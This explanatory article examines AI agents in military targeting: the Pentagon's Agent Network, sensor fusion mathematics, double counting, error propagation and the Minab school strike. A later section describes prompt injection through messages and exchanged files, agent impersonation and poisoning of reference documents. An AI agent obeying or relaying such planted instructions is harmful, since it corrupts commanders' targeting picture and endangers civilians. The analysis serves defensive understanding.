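This is the closest published example of orchestrated agents in wartime use, but the tools described work on cables, cargo flows, fuel and maintenance records, not raw sensor streams. Their mistakes are also easier to discover than targeting errors. Planners soon find out whether an airfield can take their aircraft, but a lorry that software has mislabelled as a launcher may still be recorded as one after the strike.

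Army staff have built agents for other work. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a task force that develops them with military units, using Maven and other platforms. Its examples are a cyber workflow for the 101st Airborne Division and a tool that drafts incident reports for the football World Cup. But access is uneven. In September, another US official complained to Vincent that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform.

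### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project that would bring AI agents into targeting. It is the second of seven "pace-setting" projects in the Pentagon's AI strategy. The Chief Digital and AI Office leads it with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The named contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, an orchestration software company led by military and intelligence veterans.

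The Department of War says that the agents "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and present options to commanders "within seconds". Unlike Maven Threads, which requires an analyst to ask a question, an Agent Network agent would presumably raise an alert unprompted, for example when it detects a new vehicle at the edge of a wood. According to MeriTalk, the project will start with decision-making and "predictive targeting", which it does not define. The longer-term aim is to offer agents over a common network so that units do not have to build their own.

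The Pentagon also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This rules out an agent that orders an attack. But an agent that found 40 suspicious vehicles and presented three would already have done some selecting, because the commander would choose only among those three.

The promise of options "within seconds" is incomplete without a starting point. If the time is counted from when data reaches the network, the options may still be based on a satellite image taken hours earlier.

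The announcement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the project. It does not say how the agents divide the work, how many there are, which language models they use, or how the network handles conflicting findings. It also gives no error rates or test results. The Pentagon promises "rigorous testing" throughout development and fielding, but does not say who will do it or what result would delay deployment.

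Some of the doubts reported in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* are about the technology. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each fragment of text it processes, so it cannot be relied on for tasks that require more computation. An agent can partly get around this limit by passing a calculation to conventional software, but it must first identify when this is needed.

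A Pentagon intelligence-security official who does not work on Agent Network was more worried about the number of agents. Many defence offices are starting to deploy them, and the official said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing them all would be nearly impossible. If units can build their own agents, a central test of the original software will not cover every agent that later feeds a commander's display.

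### Other armed forces

In March 2025 NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's operations, and planned to start using it within 30 days. In September 2025 the British government announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military decision-making and targeting. The work could be worth up to £750 million over five years, and the announcement is mainly about future development.

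Ukraine's armed forces use Delta, a shared battlefield map that combines drone video, satellite images and reports from troops. The Israeli army said in November 2023 that it used an AI system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to produce targets quickly. Press investigations have described Lavender, an Israeli system that marks individual people as suspected militants.

China's armed forces disclose much less about what they have in service. Procurement notices, patents and research papers show interest in using language models, including those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for military planning. However, a patent or tender can exist for years without a working system.

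### Three classes of system

These systems differ in what the AI does before a person becomes involved. Conventional systems use classifiers and ranking algorithms that do fixed jobs and put their results on a shared display. Others use a language model as an interface that answers a person's questions or turns data into text. A third group uses agents that choose their own next steps and may start work or raise an alert without a new request.

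| System | Class | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's detections, map and weapon ranking | Conventional AI | In wide US use; public demonstrations |
| NATO's Maven | Conventional AI, with language-model tools | Bought in 2025 |
| Delta | Conventional AI | In use in Ukraine |
| Habsora and Lavender | Conventional AI | Official statement on Habsora; press investigations |
| Maven Threads and similar tools | Language model as an interface | In US use |
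| NGA machine-generated reports | Language model as an interface, with no analyst editing the text | Official forecast for June 2026 |
| Danti's platform | Between interface and initiative | Used in one exercise; company claims |
| Transportation Command's agents | Initiative, for logistics | In use; one official's account |
| Agent Network | Initiative, for targeting | Announced in June 2026 |

The British partnership and the Chinese documents are too vague to classify. Danti is a borderline case because its agents compare sources and flag uncertainty on their own, but only after someone submits a request. According to ExecutiveBiz, the company says nearly all combatant commands now use its platform, which would make it more widespread than its one documented exercise suggests.

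Maven Agent Studio, the Palantir tool that supplies "interactive assistants", could belong in either of the last two classes. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which one of its agents received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next. The agent is an interface if a person has to ask for that recommendation, but it belongs in the third class if a unit sets it to run every time a drone reports something. A unit might be able to make that change without a new contract or any public announcement.

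## How separate reports are combined into one picture

To turn several reports about one place into one symbol on the map, the orchestrator, or a fusion program beneath it, must first decide whether the reports concern the same object, which engineers call data association. It then has to combine the matching reports into one estimate. A mistake in the first step makes the estimate wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. For example, combining a report about a launcher with one about a lorry produces a confident description of a vehicle that does not exist.

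### Matching reports to vehicles

The usual test for whether two reports describe the same object compares the distance between the reported positions with the errors in both. Suppose two agents each report a long vehicle at the same moment, and the positions are 40 metres apart. The errors in each agent's positions have a standard deviation of 10 metres, so about two thirds of them are smaller than that. If the two agents' errors are unrelated, the difference between their measurements of a single vehicle has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 metres. A gap of 40 metres is nearly three times as large. Along one line, a gap at least that wide would occur less than 1 per cent of the time if there were only one vehicle, so the software would normally record two.

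Delay makes this test much weaker. In the launcher example, nine minutes separate the tracker's signal from the satellite image. Unless the software can predict the lorry's movement, it must accept matches over so wide an area that many vehicles would qualify.

Matches also constrain one another. If the tracker belongs to a lorry on the road, it cannot also belong to the vehicle at the wood. Some tracking programs choose the most likely set of matches. Others keep several possible matches, weight each by its probability, and update a vehicle's position with the weighted average. Averaging avoids committing early to one set of matches, but when two vehicles are close together it can place the estimated position between them, where neither vehicle is.

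If the software mistakes one launcher for two, staff may plan two attacks. The map will no longer show the civilian driver if the software wrongly merges the launcher with the lorry.

### Combining evidence about what a vehicle is

Once the software has matched the reports, it can combine them with Bayes' rule, the standard method in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

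odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving that report if the vehicle is a launcher, divided by the probability of receiving it if the vehicle is something else. A ratio above 1 makes a launcher more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. If a detector labels 80 per cent of launchers as launchers, but also 4 per cent of other long vehicles, its "launcher" label has a ratio of 80/4, or 20.

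In a variant of the example, 1 in 50 long vehicles in the district is a launcher, so the starting probability is 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49. The signals agent has intercepted a military radio at the wood instead of a lorry's tracker. A launcher's position is ten times as likely to produce such a signal as the position of any other long vehicle.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that it is a launcher | Probability |
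|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | – | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Radar image | 20 | 20 to 49 | 29% |
| Intercept | 10 | 200 to 49 | 80% |
| Third report, if independent | 10 | 2,000 to 49 | 98% |
| Third report, if it restates the intercept | 1 | 200 to 49 | 80% |

The figure in the second row is only 29 per cent, even though the detector is good, because launchers are rare. Among 1,000 long vehicles, the detector flags 16 of the 20 launchers and about 39 of the 980 other vehicles, so most of its alarms are false.

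The imagery agent's message carried a detector score of 0.71, which is not a likelihood ratio. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that launchers make up 71 per cent of the test pictures that received a 0.71. That frequency depends on the share of all test pictures that showed launchers. A calibrated 0.71 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 if that share was half, and about 20 if it was 11 per cent. An orchestrator that receives the score without the share cannot determine how strong the evidence is.

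### The same evidence counted twice

The third report in the table comes from an agent that reads messages from allied forces. It has found a message stating that a missile unit is active at the wood. If the ally learned this from its own informant, the probability rises to about 98 per cent. But if the ally's staff wrote the message after reading the intercept, which the force had shared with them an hour earlier, it adds no new evidence, so its ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 80 per cent.

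Double counting means treating two reports as independent evidence when both derive from the same observation. Here it makes a large practical difference. At 80 per cent, one in five such vehicles is not a launcher, compared with about one in 42 at 98 per cent. A commander might reasonably ask for another drone pass at 80 per cent but strike at 98 per cent.

Two reports can share an error even if neither copied the other. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), this can happen when sensors share a source of noise, rely on the same map or prior assumption, or feed into one another, so that one stream already contains measurements from the other. Both agents in the example might have read a warning that missile units had moved into the district. If each raised its estimate because of the warning, the orchestrator would count that warning twice, even though the image and the intercept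 were independent.

Reports can also be partly dependent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to when each is right 65 per cent of the time. They are equivalent to three if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation between the reports' correctness is 0.3, about 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are verbatim copies. A rule that counts each source once therefore prevents overconfidence but discards real evidence whenever the later reports contain something new.

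Using separate agents makes it hard to see when two reports come from the same source. For example, an ally's message may be based on an intercept that one agent has already reported, but reach the orchestrator through a different agent, in different words and with no mention of the intercept. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no method that reads only the reports can reliably distinguish repetition from independent confirmation. Wording is an unreliable guide because two observers may describe the same vehicle in identical words, and two agents may describe one photograph quite differently.

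Bara also tested the problem with more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent that read invented documents. He increased the number of reports on a single piece of evidence from 1 to 32 and combined them as though they were independent. The share of cases in which the true value lay inside the calculated range fell from 94 per cent to 26 per cent. When he kept the number of reports fixed but drew them from 16 independent pieces of evidence, the problem disappeared. A program designed to remove duplicates responded mainly to wording. Changing the wording altered its count of distinct groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the true number of origins altered it by 0.04.

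The name attached to a report can matter too. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested language models with false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6 per cent of the claims after one news report and 71 per cent after three identical reports from different outlets, but none when all three came from the same outlet. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21 per cent after one report, 90 per cent after three from different outlets, and 62 per cent after three from the same outlet. An orchestrator that receives the same finding from three differently named agents is in much the same position as a model that reads the same report from three outlets.

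A note saying that the three copies were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either of these models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 per cent of the claims without the note and none with it. The models had no background knowledge of the invented people, so repetition may influence them less on familiar subjects. Even when a model does respond to such a note, the note can be written only if someone has recorded where the reports came from.

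### Two estimates of one position

The same mistake makes a position look too precise. When two agents each locate the launcher with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the ordinary method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared) and adds the weights. The sum is 1/100 + 1/100, or 1/50, so the combined variance is 50 and the standard deviation is √50, about 7 metres. This is correct if the errors are independent. If both agents took their coordinates from the same radar image, the true standard deviation is still 10 metres.

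A planner who trusted the 7-metre figure would expect a margin of 14 metres either way to cover about 95 per cent of the possible errors along one line, but it would cover only about 84 per cent. If a village were nearby, that difference could affect the choice of weapon and the estimate of civilian harm.

Often nobody knows how closely the errors are related. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method for this situation in 1997, called covariance intersection. It describes the uncertainty of each position with a covariance matrix, a small table of numbers that records how large the errors are in each direction and how they vary together. If two reports give positions a and b with covariance matrices A and B, the combined position c and its matrix C are:

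C⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

c = C[ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b]

The inverse of a covariance matrix measures how much information an estimate contains. The ordinary method adds all the information in both reports. Covariance intersection adds a fraction ω of the information in one report to 1 − ω of the information in the other, so the weights total one instead of two. Software usually chooses the ω that makes the combined uncertainty smallest. For the two estimates with an uncertainty of 10 metres, every value of ω gives a combined uncertainty of 10 metres.

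*State Estimation* (2026) explains that the result is consistent for any ω, meaning that its stated uncertainty does not understate the real uncertainty, however closely the two errors are related. This guarantee fails if an agent has understated its own error, and it does not protect against merging reports about different vehicles.

This method can overstate uncertainty. If the two estimates really are independent, it reports a margin of 10 metres where 7 would be justified, because it cannot exploit independent information. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) describes the error bound in one example as very conservative. An unnecessarily wide margin could lead a headquarters to wait for another image while the launcher drives away, or to choose a larger weapon than the target requires.

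Covariance intersection loses less precision when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one sensor is accurate to 5 metres from east to west but only 50 metres from north to south, and the other has the opposite pattern. With equal weights, covariance intersection is accurate to about 7 metres in both directions. The ordinary method would be accurate to about 5 metres if the errors were independent, so the more cautious estimate from covariance intersection is nearly as useful.

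Engineers can also reduce the problem at its source by having each node send, where possible, the difference between a new measurement and its prediction instead of a full estimate that already contains old information. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends this, along with comparing actual errors with the stated uncertainty, because a persistent mismatch suggests that the designers overlooked a correlation or a timing error.

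### When agents send sentences

All these methods need numbers with a known meaning, but language-model agents usually exchange prose. One agent may write "probable" at 55 per cent and another only at 85. A phrase such as "near the edge of the wood" cannot replace an ellipse of 600 by 200 metres. *Large Language Models and 3D Vision for Intelligent Robotic Perception and Autonomy* (2025) notes that each kind of sensor has its own noise and statistical profile, which makes fusion difficult even before anyone puts the readings into words. It suggests Bayesian fusion as one way to handle these differences.

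Even accurate verdicts can mislead the orchestrator. With the figures in the table, an imagery agent that knew the 2 per cent starting probability would report a 29 per cent chance of a launcher, and a signals agent working alone would report 17 per cent. Both could truthfully write "probably not a launcher", and an orchestrator would naturally summarise this as agreement. Averaging the two figures would give 23 per cent, but the right answer is 80 per cent. Each agent has already allowed for the rarity of launchers, and the orchestrator should allow for it only once. To do that, it needs either the likelihood ratios or the starting probability that each agent used.

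Summaries can also remove a conflict before anyone notices it. For example, a radar image might show a vehicle 12 metres long while the drone video shows one of 18 metres. If each agent reports only "long vehicle", both summaries are accurate, but the orchestrator doesn't receive the measurements that suggest there may be two vehicles.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in legal documents in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*. They planted 73 numerical contradictions across 11 document-review tasks and ran three OpenAI and Anthropic models, first as single agents and then as a lead with several workers. The workers together found both halves of a contradiction in 69 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for a single agent. Yet the teams' final reports flagged only 13 per cent of the contradictions, against 16 per cent for the single agent. The workers had passed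 both figures to the lead for only about a third of the pairs they found.

The loss was worst when no worker had seen both figures. In those cases the teams flagged 10 per cent of the contradictions, while single agents flagged 19 per cent of the same ones. When one worker had read both figures, the teams flagged 34 per cent and the single agents 23 per cent. The best overall result, 24 per cent, came from a third arrangement in which the lead could read the documents itself and delegate as much as it chose. The tasks involved text and numbers, so the percentages may not carry over to radar and video, but a sensor agent that sees only its own stream is in the same position as a worker that has seen only one of the figures.

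### How well language models weigh evidence

Even if the agents sent proper probabilities, a language model could combine them badly. Shao and colleagues tested this with artificial problems whose exact answers they could calculate. Each problem had two sources that gave three reports each. The prompt stated the starting probability, how reliable the reports were, which source each came from, and how dependent the reports were on each other.

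Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 problems. The researchers then replaced the numerical measure of dependence with a verbal description, such as a headquarters might have. On a subset of 998 problems, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 and Sol in 435. Neither model could have determined the exact answer without the missing numbers, so the drop mainly shows how much good fusion depends on information about the sources.

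Two smaller models did worse even with full information. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies of a report almost as much weight as three independent reports. GPT-6 Luna often just repeated the starting probability. The researchers ran both with reasoning switched off, so the worse results could be due to the models' size, their settings, or both.

An instruction to count each source once reduced Haiku's errors when the reports were copies. But it increased the errors of Haiku, Opus and Sol when reports from the same source contained independent information. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, so they would have passed a test of compliance even though their estimates got worse.

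Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a different bias in more than ten million trials with twelve models. When a tool or another agent proposed an answer, the models gave too little weight to their prior beliefs. In arithmetic problems, the weight on the logarithm of the prior odds was between 0.20 and 0.65, whereas Bayes' rule requires 1. At a weight of 0.4, a model would treat starting odds of 49 to 1 against a launcher as about 5 to 1 against. The image and the intercept would then produce a probability of 98 per cent, the same overconfidence as in the double-counting example, without any duplicate report. The arithmetic results don't establish whether models discount a base rate given in a prompt as heavily as their own first guess at a sum.

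Asking the orchestrator to check each finding first may not help. On logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it still adopted that answer 93 to 100 per cent of the time when solving the problem. Because a model's conclusion can contradict its own written check, an officer who reads a sensible-looking check cannot assume that it influenced the estimate.

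Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), who are developing an offline assistant for Brazilian Air Force image analysts, cite evidence that models used in aerial monitoring make overconfident errors. They want tests of such assistants to cover accuracy, calibration and how a model communicates uncertainty. For the launcher, the confidence figure would have to be reliable for that sensor, terrain and kind of target, so calibration on general questions would not be enough.

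### What language models can add

Fixed pipelines leave out any information their designers did not provide a field for, and better arithmetic cannot fix this. Davidovic imagines drone video that shows four vehicles, a ground patrol that describes "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request for a different number of trucks. A conventional program might average the counts or discard the conflicting ones. A language model could infer that the discrepancy is important, perhaps because some of the trucks are out of the camera's view. It could also connect a patrol's note about vehicles gathering by a tree line at dusk with odd thermal readings from the night before.

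Context can also help with matching. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (2026) proposes using a language model to work out which resident set off which sensor. Models trained only on sensor ID numbers tend to learn the layout of one house and struggle in another. A language model already has the information that movement in a kitchen often goes with cooking. At the wood, the equivalent might be a notice that the forestry office had suspended logging that week. No sensor would report that, but it lowers the starting odds of a timber lorry.

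The evidence for this advantage is still thin. Davidovic's examples are thought experiments, and a house is much simpler than a battlefield where people try to deceive the sensors. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) describes what its researchers believed, as recently as June 2026, was the first wide-ranging evaluation of prompting language models to fuse data. It compares the prompts with majority voting and three established methods from database research, not with military tracking software.

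Designers could have a language model interpret text and suggest which reports belong together, while ordinary code multiplies the odds and combines the positions. But the code would still need a likelihood ratio for a patrol's report of "a small convoy". Designers can estimate a detector's ratio from thousands of labelled pictures, but they may have no comparable record for a patrol's remark, in which case the ratio would be the language model's guess.

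## How an error passes from one agent to the next

In the launcher example, the orchestrator works from other agents' messages and never sees the wood, so a wrong message becomes the starting point for everything that follows. A later agent with different evidence may notice the mistake, but it may also repeat it with more detail and apparent support, which gives a commander less reason to doubt the claim.

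### Accidental errors

Suppose the radar detector has labelled the vehicle at the wood a launcher, but it is really a timber lorry. The video agent can correct the label, because its camera shows the logs. Whether it does depends largely on how the orchestrator words the request. "What is the vehicle at this point?" lets the agent answer "a lorry", but "Confirm the launcher at this point" proposes an answer, and Kawada and Kellis found that language models give proposed answers too much weight.

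A missed launcher is harder to correct than a false detection. If the detector misses a launcher, the imagery agent doesn't report it, so nothing prompts the orchestrator to send a drone. The launcher stays off the map unless another sensor picks it up.

Outdated records can also mislead agents, which compare what they detect with maps, signal libraries, lists of known military sites and no-strike lists. For example, a database might still list a sawmill near the wood as a missile depot six years after the enemy army left it. An agent that checked the entry's date and this week's satellite image could notice the stacks of timber, but one that accepted the entry without checking would be more likely to interpret long vehicles at the gate as missile trucks. If three agents consult the same database, they may agree only because they all relied on the same outdated entry.

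A language model can also invent a statement. It might write that the vehicle "was also present on Tuesday", when Tuesday's image shows an empty clearing. Ordinary code can catch some inventions by checking that the cited image exists and that the detector's log records a vehicle in it. Without that check, a second agent may put the sentence into a summary and file it. The next day a third agent might retrieve the summary, which looks like a separate intelligence report because it has a number and a date.

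A wrong match can gain support in a similar way. If the software has merged the launcher with the lorry on the road, every new sighting of either vehicle updates the same symbol. After two hours the symbol may have a dozen sightings behind it, and an officer would have reason to trust it. A check on speed would expose some of these cases. If two sightings are 12 kilometres apart and only three minutes separate them, the lorry would have to be travelling at 240 kilometres an hour, so the software should split the record in two.

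### Deception by an opponent

An opponent can design a deception to get past the later checks as well. A plywood launcher may fool a camera but not a heat sensor. A more elaborate decoy could also give off heat, reflect radar and transmit radio signals, so that several agents make the same mistake at once. Fusion then helps less, because it works best when sensors fail for different reasons. A later agent would have to look for something the decoy lacks, such as wheel tracks or a crew that comes and goes. The opponent can also disguise a real launcher as a lorry so that the agents miss it.

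An opponent can also attack agents that use language models by placing instructions in a web page or message, in the hope that an agent will read and follow them. The danger increases if that agent passes the instructions on in its finding, because the orchestrator then receives them from a trusted program. Braga and colleagues cite tests of attacks on agents that communicate with each other, which included programs that impersonated other agents and malicious instructions in the files the agents exchanged. In the worst result, the attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time in systems without adequate safeguards. The tests did not involve military systems.

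Braga and colleagues also warn that someone can corrupt the reference documents an agent consults. A planted entry looks to the agents just like an outdated one, except that it may have a recent date. Comparing dates, which might have exposed the sawmill, would then make the false entry more believable.

### Six steps in a row

Small error rates add up quickly when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a recommendation requires six steps: detect the vehicle, match the reports, identify the vehicle, locate it, check the site against the no-strike list, and write the result. Each step is right 95 per cent of the time, and the recommendation is sound only if all six are right:

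0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

About one recommendation in four would contain an error. For 95 per cent of recommendations to be free of errors, each step would have to be right just over 99 per cent of the time.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, fog or a good decoy may cause several steps to fail together, which concentrates the errors in fewer recommendations. If all six steps failed in exactly the same cases, 95 per cent of the recommendations would be sound, compared with 70 per cent if no two steps failed in the same case.

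The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects any errors. If a check after each step found and repaired half of that step's errors, each step would be right 97.5 per cent of the time and the whole chain 86 per cent. Finally, the calculation assumes that any error makes the final result wrong, although a position that is two metres out may make no difference.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines a related case in which agents work side by side and any uncaught error spoils the combined result. If the agents' errors are independent, using n agents multiplies the probability of failure by at most n. A central hub that checks every agent's output lowers that probability. With six agents that each fail 5 per cent of the time, the combined result fails 26 per cent of the time, about 5.3 times as often as a single agent. If the hub catches half the errors,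 the combined result fails 14 per cent of the time, about 2.8 times as often as a single agent.

The proof assumes that the hub detects roughly the same share of errors in every sub-task. An orchestrator is unlikely to do so, because it can spot a missing image number much more easily than an outdated entry in a database that it also uses.

### Ten thousand vehicles

Even one step can produce many errors if it handles enough vehicles. Suppose a detector scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It flags 90 per cent of the launchers (its sensitivity) and 1 per cent of the other vehicles (its false-alarm rate). The orchestrator can then send the flagged vehicles to a second detector with the same rates.

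| Stage | Launchers | Other vehicles | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged by the first detector | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Flagged by both, if their errors are independent | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| Flagged by both, if they make the same errors | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The first detector correctly rules out 99 per cent of the lorries but still gives 90 true and 99 false detections. Requiring a second detector with independent errors to agree removes nearly all the false detections, but raises the number of missed launchers from 10 to 19. If the second detector makes the same errors as the first, all 99 false detections remain, and the commander would receive 189 detections marked as agreed by two sensors.

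These figures hold only if both rates stay the same in the terrain where the force is operating. They also assume that the opponent does not try to deceive the detectors. If the opponent added 50 decoys good enough to fool both detectors, the independent pair would flag 81 launchers and 51 other objects, and the share of flagged objects that are launchers would fall from 99 to 61 per cent.

### What a central coordinator can catch

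In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) from Google and MIT tested how much a system's layout affects its results. They compared a single agent with four kinds of multi-agent system. In the independent kind, agents worked alone and a program only joined their answers together. In the centralised kind, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the answers, much like the hub-and-spoke layout described earlier. In the decentralised kind, the agents debated with one another. The hybrid kind combined an orchestrator with direct contact between agents.

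The study covered 260 combinations of model, layout and test. The six tests were web research, financial analysis, planning in the computer game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. Every layout had the same tools, instructions and average budget of 4,800 tokens (the fragments of text that language models process).

| Layout | Tasks solved, all tests | Trace-level error factor | Financial analysis, against one agent | Minecraft planning, against one agent |
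|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | – | – |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | +57% | −70.0% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | +80.8% | −50.3% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | +74.5% | −41.5% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | +73.1% | −39.1% |

Kim and colleagues calculated the factor of 17.2 for uncoordinated agents from traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did, as an estimate of the extra work caused by failures between agents. It does not mean that these agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed 53 per cent of the tasks. When the researchers compared failed tasks, the multi-agent systems failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The trace factor also did not significantly predict success once they had accounted for other features of the systems, such as efficiency and the amount of communication.

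The independent layout is also an extreme case, because its final program made no comparisons, whereas comparing reports is a basic part of what a fusion system does. The result for the centralised layout is more relevant to the military designs described earlier.

Kim and colleagues also counted particular kinds of mistake. Agents sometimes failed to mention something they had already established, as when the orchestrator leaves the lorry driver out of its paragraph about the launcher. This happened in 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of cases at baseline, but in 8.3 per cent with a central coordinator. Accumulated numerical errors fell less, from a baseline of 20.9 to 24.1 per cent to 18.3 per cent with a central coordinator, and the hybrid layout made them more common.

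However, a coordinator does not always help. In the legal-document experiment from the previous section, worker agents found most of the planted contradictions, but the lead agents' final reports flagged few of them. A coordinator can correct a contradiction only if it receives both conflicting statements and its instructions tell it to look for contradictions.

### Which parts of targeting can run side by side

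The gains in financial analysis came from work that divides naturally into separate tasks. One agent examined news about regulation, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined the results. Reading sensor streams divides in a similar way, because the imagery agent and the signals agent can each work without the other's findings.

In Minecraft, by contrast, each action changes what the player can do next. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to make the wall, which was the only necessary work. The messages between them used up tokens that the agents needed for reasoning.

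The path from identification to recommendation is more like the wall. Staff must identify the vehicle before they can decide whether they may attack it. The choice of weapon depends on the type of vehicle and its exact position. The estimate of civilian harm depends on the weapon, and a high estimate may send the staff back to choose another. Some work can still overlap, since a program can check the no-strike list as soon as it has a position. But designers who gave each step to a separate agent would be dividing the kind of task on which every multi-agent layout in the study did worse than a single agent.

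The sizes of the gains and losses probably won't carry over to a military system. The fixed budget accounts for part of the losses, and a headquarters could give its agents more computing power. The tests used text, with no radar images or live video, and nobody was trying to deceive the agents. Minecraft shows a player immediately whether the recipe worked, but staff may not learn until after a strike, if at all, that a vehicle was a lorry. Two of the six tests used only 20 tasks for each combination, so each of their results is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

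The study's rankings of layouts are more dependable than its estimates of how much they differ in performance. The researchers' statistical model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best layout for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing. Their most robust finding was that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and newer models solve more tasks alone. This could weaken the performance argument for dividing the work, but it would not affect the arguments from secrecy and limited bandwidth.

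Braga and colleagues cite research in which language-model agents did well on short tasks but much worse on long ones, because they planned badly, forgot earlier information and accumulated errors. They therefore want designers to test a military system at several task lengths. For example, a system that reliably identifies a parked launcher may become unreliable after tracking it for six hours.

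### Can one language model check another?

Vishal Sikka's argument about computation, mentioned earlier, also applies to checking. If a problem needs more operations than a language model can perform, a second model with the same limit can't reliably verify the first one's answer. Problems can grow quickly. For example, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten reports with ten vehicles.

One reply is that the limit applies to each fragment of text, so a model can perform more operations by writing out its working. Another is that the agent can use conventional software, since standard matching algorithms find the best pairing without trying every combination. Both replies have merit, but in the second case the agent still has to describe the problem correctly to the software. The limit also explains few of the errors above, since noticing stacks of timber at a supposed missile depot, for example,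 takes very little computation.

### Detection accuracy in the field

The calculation with 10,000 vehicles assumed a good detector, but public figures for Maven are less encouraging. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, an article republished by the Argentine defence university UNDEF, cites specialists who say that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Maven did much worse in snow, but that result is more than two years old and is weak evidence of how the current models perform.

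A single accuracy figure is also hard to use, because it combines missed objects with false alarms. Suppose the 60 per cent were the detector's sensitivity and the false-alarm rate were still 1 per cent. The detector would flag 60 of the 100 launchers, miss the other 40, and wrongly flag 99 other vehicles. With a higher false-alarm rate, launchers would make up a smaller share of the flagged vehicles.

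Errors by different agents may not be independent. Snow, for example, covers every vehicle in a district at once and changes the background in every picture. Two agents that both use optical cameras could make the same mistakes on the same morning, even if their models came from different suppliers.

### The strike on a school in Minab

A strike in Iran shows how much damage an outdated record can do. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

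Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's account in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and US records still classified it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school was also active on social media and had a website, according to Air Force Times.

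At least one American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019. But the analyst recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database, which is used for targeting, so the correction never reached the people who needed it.

According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, a year after the picture with the play markings. The public accounts do not explain this discrepancy.

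Later steps offered chances to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, and that it was unclear why they expected this. The two accounts are compatible if the alerts were in a system other than Maven, and harder to reconcile otherwise.

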